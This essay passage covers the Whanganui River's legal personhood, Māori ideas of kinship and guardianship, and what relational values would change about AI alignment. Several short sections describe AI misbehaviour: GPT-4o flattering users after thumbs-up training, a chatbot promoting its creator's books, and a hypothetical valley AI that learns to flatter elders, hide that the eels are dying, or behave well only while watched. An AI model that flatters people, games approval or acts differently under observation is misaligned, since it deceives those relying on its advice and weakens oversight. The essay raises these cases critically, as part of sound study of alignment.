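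The values matter more in the rebuilding of Whanganui's port. *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) describes how staff and contractors attend inductions to learn the four values, and how a group of local subtribes oversees the project's application of the Act. Under New Zealand's planning law at the time, developers were expected to "avoid, remedy or mitigate" damage. Under the port's own framework, the project also considers how its work can restore the river to abundance. A dredging crew, for example, is now supposed to increase the number of fish in the river, not just limit how many it kills.

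The Act also created a 17-member group to write a strategy for the whole river. Its members come from the tribes, councils, conservation, tourism, farming and the power company Genesis Energy. The Revelator reports that the final strategy has passed. Officials must now consider it when they review their plans.

### Who still decides

Simon (2026) argues in *The limits of legal personhood* that the law celebrates Māori ideas while leaving power with the state. Officials consult Māori but make the decisions themselves. The state also created the roles of the people who speak for the river, so the river becomes a legal subject "only through human proxies". Reynecke, a legal scholar, is harsher and calls the law an "instrumentally hollow framework".

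The complaint about proxies would apply to any arrangement, even one that Māori designed and ran alone, because a river always needs someone to speak for it. The complaint about power is much stronger, and the text of the Act supports it. The Act preserves existing private property rights in the river, as well as rights to water, fish and plants, unless another provision expressly changes them.

The most important case is the diversion of the river's water. According to InforMEA (2006), the Tongariro power scheme sends water from the Whanganui's headwaters down the Waikato River, where it passes through eight hydroelectric dams. In 2001, regional councils gave Genesis 53 permits for this, each lasting 35 years. Māori groups appealed, and in 2004 the Environment Court recognized that the diversion harmed them spiritually as well as physically and cut the term to ten years. The Eco Jurisprudence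 Monitor notes that a higher court reversed the shorter term in 2006. The 2017 Act gave the river ownership of its bed but not of its water, and did not cancel anyone's right to take that water.

Cribb and colleagues are more hopeful. They interviewed more than 30 people and concluded that authority is moving toward subtribes and communities. Local councils, for example, hold only four of the 17 seats on the strategy group. Cribb and colleagues think the law works as a way of applying Indigenous law, and that outsiders pay too much attention to the river's personhood. Cribb is descended from the river's tribes, and a trust belonging to the tribes supported the research. This probably helped with access but also makes the research less independent.

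Raffaele Sindoni, a Yale doctoral student, interviewed about 40 people, including farmers, foresters and members of Parliament. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026) reports his preliminary finding that the culture is slowly shifting, with officials and some white farmers rethinking what they owe the river, a few of them reluctantly. This fits what Cribb and colleagues heard. Interviews can't show whether the water is cleaner or the eels have come back, so someone should measure that too.

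*Reimagining riverine rights* (2025) compares the Whanganui with rivers in Bangladesh and Australia and finds that the effect of legal status depends on whether the wider system of government can put it into practice. The Whanganui law relies on other Acts for this, and the government has been replacing the main one, the Resource Management Act. In its *New Planning System factsheet 11*, the Ministry for the Environment promises that officials under the new system will have to give "equivalent effect" to settlements like the Whanganui one. The practical effect of the river's status in 2050 will depend partly on how officials interpret that phrase.

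### The philosophy of ancestors and descendants

Two Māori philosophers have explained why people might owe such duties at all. One of them, Christine Winter, challenges the usual Western theories in *Subjects of Intergenerational Justice* (2022). Sophie Chao, in *On Dr Christine Winter's Subjects of Intergenerational Justice* (University of Sydney, 2021), picks out two of the assumptions Winter attacks, the focus on property and the picture of time as a straight line of progress. Both could work against descendants. If a river is property, its owner may use it up unless someone else has a claim to it, and people who don't exist yet can't make one. If history is progress, later generations will be richer than we are and can look after themselves.

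According to the student newspaper Honi Soit, Winter instead built a lecture around the *pepeha*, a Māori way of introducing oneself through ancestors, lands and waters. A person who gives a pepeha names the relationships they were born into, which already carry responsibilities.

Krushil Watene's *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice* describes *whakapapa*, literally "to place in layers", as a system of relationships that goes back to the origins of the universe and as far forward as anyone can imagine. Relatives include animals, plants, rivers and even knowledge. *Kaitiakitanga*, the guardianship that Te Hiku applies to its recordings, is the set of practices that keeps these relationships healthy. One is the *rāhui*, a temporary ban. When a disease was killing kauri trees in the Waitākere forest near Auckland, the local tribe, Te Kawerau ā Maki, restricted people's access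 so that the forest could recover, and bore some of the burden itself.

Watene also uses a Pacific saying that people walk backwards into the future. They can see the past in front of them but not the future behind them. Philosophers often stress that our descendants are at our mercy, but she points out that we are also at theirs, because they will decide how to remember us and whether to carry on what we started. This is true, though our power over them is far greater, since we can poison their river.

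Duties to a line of descendants also avoid a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A major decision, such as building a dam, changes who meets whom and so who is born. The people living beside the dam in 2200 can't complain that it made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. But a nation that owes its descendants a healthy river owes it to whoever they turn out to be, just as a school must heat the classroom before it knows which children will enroll.

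### Longtermism, and an example with numbers

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill, its best-known defender, argues that future people matter as much as we do and that there could be an enormous number of them. At 100 million births a year, another 800,000 years of humanity would add 80 trillion people.

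Suppose a river council can fund only one of four projects, each certain to work. The table compares three ways of judging them. The first applies a discount rate of 3 percent a year, as economists might for money. The second counts everyone equally, and the third is based on what people owe to their own lineage.

| Project | Discounted at 3% a year | Counting everyone equally | Duty to one's own line |
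|---|---|---|---|
| Save 10 community members today | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Save 100 of their descendants in 175 years | 0.6 | 100 | Yes |
| Save 1,000 unrelated people in 10,000 years | Almost 0 | 1,000 | Not on a narrow reading |
| Add 10,000 happy people to the population in 10,000 years | Almost 0 | 10,000, if extra happy lives make the world better | No, as long as the line continues |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life in the seventh generation, 175 years from now, counts for about 1/176 of a life today. A council that used this rate would save ten people today rather than a hundred people in the seventh generation. Longtermists and followers of the seventh generation principle both think this is wrong. Discounting money can make sense, since people can invest it and their descendants may be richer, but a child who gets sick from bad water in 2200 suffers as much as one who gets sick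 today.

The two views differ on the third row, though less in practice than in the table. Longtermists don't discount for time, but they do adjust for uncertainty. If the third project had a 1 in 10,000 chance of still working after 10,000 years, it would save 0.1 people on average. The second project, with a 50 percent chance, would save 50, so a longtermist council would also choose the descendants.

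The disagreement returns when the numbers are very large. If 80 trillion people could follow us, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 80,000 lives on average, far more than the hundred descendants. A council that thinks in terms of its own line of descendants also has strong reason to prevent extinction, which would end that line. But it may refuse to give up those hundred descendants for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and many people who aren't Indigenous would agree.

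The fourth row is a deeper disagreement, about whether it is good to create additional happy people. MacAskill thinks it is, although some people who call themselves longtermists doubt it. Duties to a line of descent require that there be descendants and that they live well, so a family with three thriving grandchildren hasn't failed its ancestors by not having thirty. A nation that lost most of its people to epidemics and removal may still badly want more children, so that enough of them speak the language and know the ceremonies. But that reason no longer applies once there are enough, whereas the reason to add happy lives applies however many people there already are.

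Most longtermists care about beings that can feel, so they would protect the Whanganui for the sake of people and perhaps fish. If engineers could pipe the water away and keep every person and eel just as happy somewhere else, a longtermist would have little objection, but Winter and Watene would see this as breaking a relationship with the river as a relative.

### What about strangers?

If people owe duties to their own ancestors and descendants, someone who is neither seems to have no claim on them. This objection is serious because many of the worst harms to future people will cross borders, as greenhouse gases do.

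Watene's account answers the objection directly by counting "all human beings" as relatives. However, if everybody is a relative, kinship no longer explains why the Whanganui tribes have a special responsibility for the Whanganui River. The natural solution is that kinship comes in degrees. Whakapapa records separations as well as connections, so a person can owe something to everyone and more to closer relatives. Most people already live this way, feeding their own children first without thinking it acceptable for other children to starve. But degrees of kinship don't settle how much people owe distant relatives, which is what the objector wanted to know.

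Another reply is that strangers in the far future may be descendants too. Someone with two children, whose descendants each have two more, would have 128 descendants in the seventh generation and about a billion in the thirtieth, some 750 years from now. The true number is smaller because distant cousins marry and the lines overlap, but family lines also spread. Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Joseph Chang estimated in 2004 that everyone who lived a few thousand years ago is either an ancestor of all living people or of none. If the same holds in the future, the thousand "unrelated" people in the table would almost certainly be the council's descendants. A lineage view therefore has more difficulty with strangers who are alive now, or who will be born in fifty years on the other side of the world, than with strangers in the far future.

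The Whanganui law also extends beyond blood descendants. It treats people adopted into a family, including by Māori custom, as descendants of the tribes' ancestors, and the first of its four values includes the health of "other communities of the River". A Samoan nurse who moves to Whanganui, for example, benefits from a clean river without having ancestors there.

This doesn't help people who live somewhere else. The diverted headwaters make electricity for homes outside the valley, and hydropower produces far less carbon dioxide than burning gas or coal. If the water went back to the Whanganui and gas plants replaced the lost power, the river's people would gain, but people elsewhere would bear some of the harm from a warmer climate. The tribes could fairly reply that they never agreed to supply the rest of the country, and that the country could build wind farms.

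## What kinship would change about the goals given to AI

Under the Whanganui law, a council has to consider the river itself before it lets anyone take gravel. If the council asked an AI system for advice, the answer would depend partly on the system's alignment target, and the usual targets are mostly about people. The writers on kinship have not set out a complete alternative, but their proposals suggest four changes:

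| Change | What a developer would do differently | What stays unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts: land, water and other beings as well as people | Test whether the system's advice considers the river and the fish when the user doesn't mention them | How to weigh a fish against a person, and who knows what is good for a river |
| What is valued: the state of relationships as well as individual preferences | Follow families and neighbors for months or years, as well as rating single answers | Which relationships are worth keeping |
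| Who decides: a community, under its own protocol | Let the community's governing body write, change and withdraw the system's instructions | Who speaks for a divided community |
| What the AI is: a relation with duties, not a servant | Give the system a defined role, state whom it answers to, and let it decline some tasks | What people owe it in return |

### Rivers and relationships as goals

Sebastián Lehuedé of King's College London studied resistance to a data center that Google planned in Chile. He observed that Indigenous peoples and local communities see water as an agent in their daily lives as well as something to own, according to Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026).

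Developers already give some weight to other beings. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes the welfare of non-human beings among the things they should weigh. An eel could count under that rule if eels can feel, but a river probably couldn't. A developer could still measure a river's flow and temperature and count its fish, but would then have to decide what it means for a river to do well. A spring flood that clears silt off the gravel helps fish spawn but can damage houses on the bank.

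The second change is to how developers train models. They commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that this method aims at average preferences and overlooks legitimate differences between groups.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) raises the more basic objection that preferences are a "thin" record of what people value. A wink and a twitch, for example, are the same eyelid movement, and only someone who understands the situation can tell them apart. Schmer-Galunder's alternative, "thick alignment", comes from Alondra Nelson, whose work on Afrofuturism inspired Dillon's term.

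Schmer-Galunder also compares AI to German scientific forestry, in which foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away everything else. Timber production rose, but the soil got worse and the forests began to die, and the damage became obvious only after several generations. This is a good warning about narrow targets, but it isn't an argument for relationships in particular, because a forester who only wanted to maximize timber over two hundred years would also have had reason to keep the undergrowth.

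Companion chatbots provide a stronger argument for measuring relationships. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the main alignment methods judge one output at a time, so they miss effects that build up over a long relationship. A user could gradually stop calling friends even if every reply were kind and accurate. A developer who followed users for a year might notice this, but would also have to judge which relationships are good, since it is a good sign if a woman stops calling a brother who bullies her.

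### Power over the system and duties toward it

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both rank whose instructions a model should follow. Roughly, the company's rules come first, then the instructions of whoever builds a product with the model, then the user's. Neither ranking has a separate place for a community. A tribal council could take the second place by building a product itself, which would let it write standing instructions for everyone who uses that product. But the company's rules would still override the council's instructions, and the company could still retire the model.

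Control over what a system is used for matters more than control over its answers. Jason Edward Lewis told The Good Robot podcast that people who correct bias in face recognition software can miss a larger bias, the belief that watching a whole town with cameras is acceptable. To take the cameras down, a community would need control of the system, not just a role in rating its accuracy.

The fourth change is the least developed. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to an employee, but concedes that Claude isn't paid and can't quit. The ceremonial helper from the Honolulu workshops has the same problem.

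Letting an AI refuse also raises a safety question, because a system that controls the gates of a dam must not ignore an order to stop. A developer could let the AI decline a task and explain why, but not let it resist when people correct it or switch it off. The AI would then have less freedom than a human relative, who can walk out over a disagreement, and that is a reason to doubt that "relation" is the right word.

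### An invented valley

AI already has a role in looking after land. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that it can help communities monitor deforestation, fires and illegal extraction. The example below is invented and goes further.

A valley has 1,000 residents, all from one Indigenous nation. Of these, 700 live in a town, 200 farm, and 100 belong to families who have looked after the stream's eels for generations. Their council asks an AI system to recommend a plan for the stream, and every resident rates each plan from 0 to 10.

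| Plan | 700 townspeople | 200 farmers | 100 eel keepers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert: send all the summer water to farms and turbines, so that the lower stream runs dry | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Share: take a third of the water, and none while the eels migrate | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5,900 |
| Restore: take no water | 3 | 2 | 10 | 3,500 |

A system that adds up preferences will recommend Divert. But suppose the nation's protocol requires the council to choose the most popular plan that lets the stream reach the sea in every season. Divert breaks this rule, so a system that follows the protocol will recommend Share.

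The developer could try to get the same result by giving the stream a vote. If the stream rates Divert 0 and Share 10, its vote must carry the weight of more than 110 people's votes to overcome Divert's lead of 1,100 points. It is hard to see how a developer could tell whether that is too much weight or too little. The protocol works without this number because it doesn't let people trade the stream's survival for points.

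A defender of preferences can reply that adding them up is only one way to combine them. Choosing the plan that is best for the worst-off group also leads to Share, where the lowest rating is 5.

The two approaches give different results if the town offers the eel keepers money and they now rate Divert at 6. All three groups then prefer Divert to Share, so any reasonable way of combining their preferences will put Divert ahead, but the protocol still forbids Divert.

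This is the hardest case for a relational target, because the protocol stops 1,000 people from doing something they all want. The nation could answer that the eels and the unborn didn't rate the plans, and that the eel keepers had no right to sell their duty to the stream. This answer is convincing only if the nation can change its protocol, perhaps after a year of meetings. Making the rule slow to change protects people from a tempting offer, but if nobody could change it, it might keep them poor after the reasons for it have gone. The AI system should therefore tell the council that the protocol forbids Divert and that every group prefers Divert to Share.

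The example is also easier because everyone in it belongs to the nation. If the townspeople were outsiders, they could ask why a protocol they never accepted should bind them. The answer would depend on treaties and law, so an AI developer couldn't settle it.

### Pluralistic alignment

Some AI researchers are already trying to move beyond average preferences. Pluralistic alignment means building models that serve people with differing values, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with aligning everyone's model to a "Silicon Valley default". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three versions, which would work differently in the valley with its original ratings:

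- **Overton:** the model presents the range of reasonable answers, so it describes all three plans.
- **Steerable:** the model adopts a perspective that someone chooses. Asked to answer as an eel keeper, it recommends Restore.
- **Distributional:** the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. Asked many times for the best plan, it says Divert 90 percent of the time and Restore 10 percent.

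The distributional model never recommends Share, because Share is nobody's first choice. A steerable model would recommend it if the council gave the model the protocol as the perspective to adopt. Steerable alignment therefore comes closest of the three to meeting the Honolulu guidelines.

Much of this research relies on surveys, which work badly for small nations. *PLURAL* (2026) uses survey answers from 156,658 people to build a dataset for aligning models. The surveys use representative samples from each country and translations into widely spoken languages. A sample of 4,000 Canadians would include, on average, fewer than one member of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation.

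Weighting groups by size has a similar effect. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes another team's method, which weights models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, by how representative each is of the whole population. Weighting by size is reasonable for describing national opinion, but in Canada it would give a nation of 4,000 people about 0.01% of the weight, even on a question about its own river.

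Researchers can measure small groups separately. *CommunityBench* (2026), for example, tests how well models align with particular communities. But predicting a community's opinions, even perfectly, is not the same as asking the community to decide. People can also decide something together that none of them would have written on a survey.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also describes Collective Constitutional AI, which comes closer because members of the public deliberate about a model's principles. But they take part as individual citizens, so an eel keeper would have no more say about eels than anyone else.

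### The 2026 study of Māori and Navajo values

*Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026) applies two ideas to AI: kaitiakitanga, the Māori practice of guardianship, and hózhó, a Navajo principle of harmony and balance. According to Mongabay, Ray and Ray suggest that such knowledge gives people an ethical basis for asking whether a proposed model justifies its environmental impact. This question arises before anyone trains the model, whereas most alignment research assumes that someone will build it.

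*Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance* (Ray, 2024), a preprint, proposes Indigenous advisory boards, environmental assessments at every stage of development, and water management models that include *mauri*, or life force, alongside the water's chemistry. But a company can still ignore an advisory board, and someone would still have to decide how much harm to a river's mauri would justify a higher water bill.

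The preprint also wrongly credits Māori tribes with restoring the Whitefish River, which is in North America, and wrongly describes Angie Abdilla as a Torres Strait Islander.

Ray and Ray acknowledge that their mechanisms remain theoretical until communities validate or refine them. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology expert, told Mongabay that treating kaitiakitanga and hózhó as equivalent units in a comparison is itself colonial, because it loses what is specific to each. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, pointed out that Navajo people in high deserts and river valleys have their own local knowledge, and she doubts that anyone could translate it into AI.

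Taiuru's objection also applies to the four general changes in the table above, because they combine ideas from several peoples. A developer can use them to decide what to ask a community, but still needs the community's answers. Taiuru fears that Indigenous people will "be left behind" if they don't speak out, and doesn't conclude that they should stay away from AI.

### When a community disagrees

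Letting a community decide is harder when its members are fighting. In Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026), Roberto Anacé, a leader of the Anacé people in Brazil, says a project on their land has separated relatives and brought out "ambition and hatred".

Adding up preferences doesn't avoid conflict, since it lets the majority outvote the eel keepers. Protocol can help, because it may specify who speaks first or whose agreement a decision needs. But sometimes people disagree about whose protocol applies, as when the Lubicon Lake Band said that the site of Woodland Cree's data center was on its territory too. An AI system could then describe the dispute and decline to recommend anything. This is often the right response, but it can favor one side, because if the turbines are already running, the stream stays dry while people argue.

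Members with little power have the most to lose when a community decides what an AI system should do. In Pyle's story, the clan's leader defends shutting Migizi out in winter by saying that kinship requires it, and an AI system that answered only to the leader would help enforce the exclusion. Developers could set two minimum conditions: any member may use a different system without permission, and no local rule can stop the AI from helping someone in danger. Many communities would agree to both, but a developer who imposes them on a community that doesn't agree is no longer letting that community decide.

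### One model for many places

Lewis also said on The Good Robot podcast that good technology responds to local conditions. He acknowledged that people have benefited greatly from technology designed for hundreds of millions of users, but said it has overwritten things that matter to particular communities. A chatbot with users in every country can't follow one community's protocol everywhere.

Two layers of rules would partly solve this. The company would set a few that apply everywhere, such as refusing to help anyone make a biological weapon, and each community would add its own for the services it runs. But some choices can't be made locally, because by the time a community customizes a model, the company has already used the electricity and recordings to train it. Many communities would therefore need to answer Ray and Ray's question about environmental impact together, and nobody has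 a protocol for doing that.

Even people who sympathize with Indigenous communities find it difficult to write good rules that apply everywhere. Paul (2025), in *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology*, draws partly on Indigenous thought and asks who holds power over a technology and whether communities can refuse it. But Paul's list also requires technology to be open-source and to give all people access to all parts of the Earth. Te Hiku's guardianship license would fail the open-source requirement, and a rāhui that closes a forest to protect it from disease conflicts with the access requirement.

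### Aiden Cinnamon Tea and misplaced trust

People who think of an AI system as a relative may trust it too much. Monti and colleagues (2026) warn that companion apps such as Replika target lonely people, and cite research on social robots in which people are wrongly led to believe that a machine can reciprocate. Kinship requires reciprocity, so a kinship approach could easily encourage this belief.

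Mistaking a chatbot for a conscious being can be dangerous. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* quotes someone who began treating a chatbot as if it were conscious, at first as "a sort of hypothetical". About a week after first using the chatbot, this person had a psychotic episode that lasted a week and a half. A single account can't show how common such cases are.

Flattery makes misplaced trust worse. According to the newsletter *AI friends too cheap to meter*, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users because its training rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up from them.

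Vanessa Andreotti, dean of education at the University of Victoria in Canada, designed a chatbot called Aiden Cinnamon Tea, which her collective, GTDF, recognized as a member. It is a version of ChatGPT, according to the podcast Accidental Gods. It is supposed to resist quick fixes and pull people toward "complexity, discomfort, and relational accountability", according to DS106's *Experiment with Metarelational AI Prompting with Aiden Cinnamon Tea*. GTDF launched it alongside a free book, *Burnout From Humans* (2025), written mostly from Aiden's perspective.

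*Your Prompt Is Not My Emergency* (Andreotti, 2025), co-written with the chatbot, argues that people who treat AI like a vending machine are practicing the way they treat land, water and one another. Like the 2018 essay's argument about slaves, this claim needs evidence that the habit spreads beyond AI.

In the book, Aiden complains of "relational burnout" from users who shout commands. This is a joke, but a lonely reader could take it literally, and language models don't get tired. GTDF also writes in *Yellow Silicon Circuit* that relationships, as well as programming, shape Aiden. In an ordinary chatbot, a conversation changes the text that the model responds to, and perhaps some saved notes, but not the underlying model. A user who feels that Aiden has grown through their friendship is probably mistaken.

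*Standing in the Swell* reproduces a chat in which Aiden introduces itself by recommending its own book, then recommends two of Andreotti's, calling them "luminous, gritty, and unflinchingly tender". People know to discount an aunt's praise for her family's books, but they may not discount Aiden's in the same way.

Andreotti's colleagues are aware of some of these dangers. The Meta-Relationality Institute's *Clearing the Field* (2025), a guide to difficult conversations about AI, lists the theft of Indigenous knowledge and the misuse of water among AI's harms, and treats refusing AI as a principled choice. It also distinguishes "solipsistic" bots, which affirm a user's ideology, from experimental ones like Aiden.

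It isn't obvious that Aiden belongs in the second group. People who seek it out probably share Andreotti's criticisms of modern life, so a chatbot that repeats them may be affirming its users. Researchers could test this by having an oil executive and a GTDF supporter each describe their views to Aiden and to ordinary ChatGPT. Judges who didn't know which chatbot had replied could count how often each chatbot gave each person a good reason to reconsider. Without such a test, Aiden is evidence that a developer can make a chatbot talk like a relative, but not that doing so makes it more honest.

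Defenders of kinship can reply that treating something as a relation doesn't require trusting it. Keith Goulet, the Cree knowledge keeper whom Pechawis consulted, would accept an AI only "with a proviso", and a Māori community might see one as a dangerous taniwha. This is a good answer for people who know those traditions, but to everyone else "kin" suggests somebody who loves them. A developer who uses the word should therefore also stop the system from claiming feelings and have it disclose its owner.

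### Why good relations don't guarantee good behavior

Calling a machine a relative doesn't change what it has learned to do. Suppose the council in the invented valley trains its AI by asking the elders after each meeting whether the AI behaved as a good relation. The AI will learn to do whatever makes the elders say yes, which could be giving careful advice, but could also be flattering them or not telling them that the eels are dying. The state of a relationship is also harder to measure than the flow of a stream, so a relational target may be easier to game than an ordinary one.

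Families correct relatives who misbehave, and the council could correct the AI by withdrawing it from meetings. But excluding a nephew works because he cares what the family thinks of him, and nobody knows how to make sure an AI system cares that way.

A relational approach gives people reasons to watch a system for years and the authority to stop it. Both would help them catch visible failures, such as a stream running dry, but are less useful against a system that behaves well only while people are checking. Technical work to find out what a model has actually learned is necessary whichever goal its developers choose.

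### Whether the river is a precedent for AI

A legal person doesn't have to be conscious, as the examples of companies and the Whanganui River show. So a lack of feelings wouldn't by itself prevent a government from making an AI system a legal person. But a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognize the legal personhood of AI, land or bodies of water.

The reasons for protecting the Whanganui River mostly don't apply to AI. Parliament was settling the claims of tribes who had lived with the river for centuries and whom the Crown had wronged. There is also only one Whanganui River. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and replace it next year, so a court would need to know which of them was the legal person.

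Legal personhood for AI could also help developers avoid liability. If a chatbot were a legal person and gave someone fatal medical advice, its developer might argue that the family should sue the chatbot, which owns nothing. The river has two guardians who must act in its interests, and a chatbot would need guardians independent of the company that can change what it says.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes four levels of moral standing for AI, with obligations that grow as the relationship deepens. It doesn't claim that current systems are conscious. One danger is that a company could raise its product's standing by making lonely users more attached to it. It would be safer to give the company obligations to its users, which wouldn't require the AI to have any standing. For example, the company could be required to give notice before it changes or shuts down an AI companion that someone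 has talked to every day for years.

Ray's preprint applies a similar New Zealand law to AI in a more useful way. The Te Urewera Act of 2014 made a forested region of the North Island a legal entity. Ray suggests that recognizing nature's rights can guide developers toward AI systems that stay within ecological limits. In the invented valley, this would mean making the stream a legal person and keeping the AI as an adviser. If the AI recommended Divert, the stream's guardians could challenge the plan in court.
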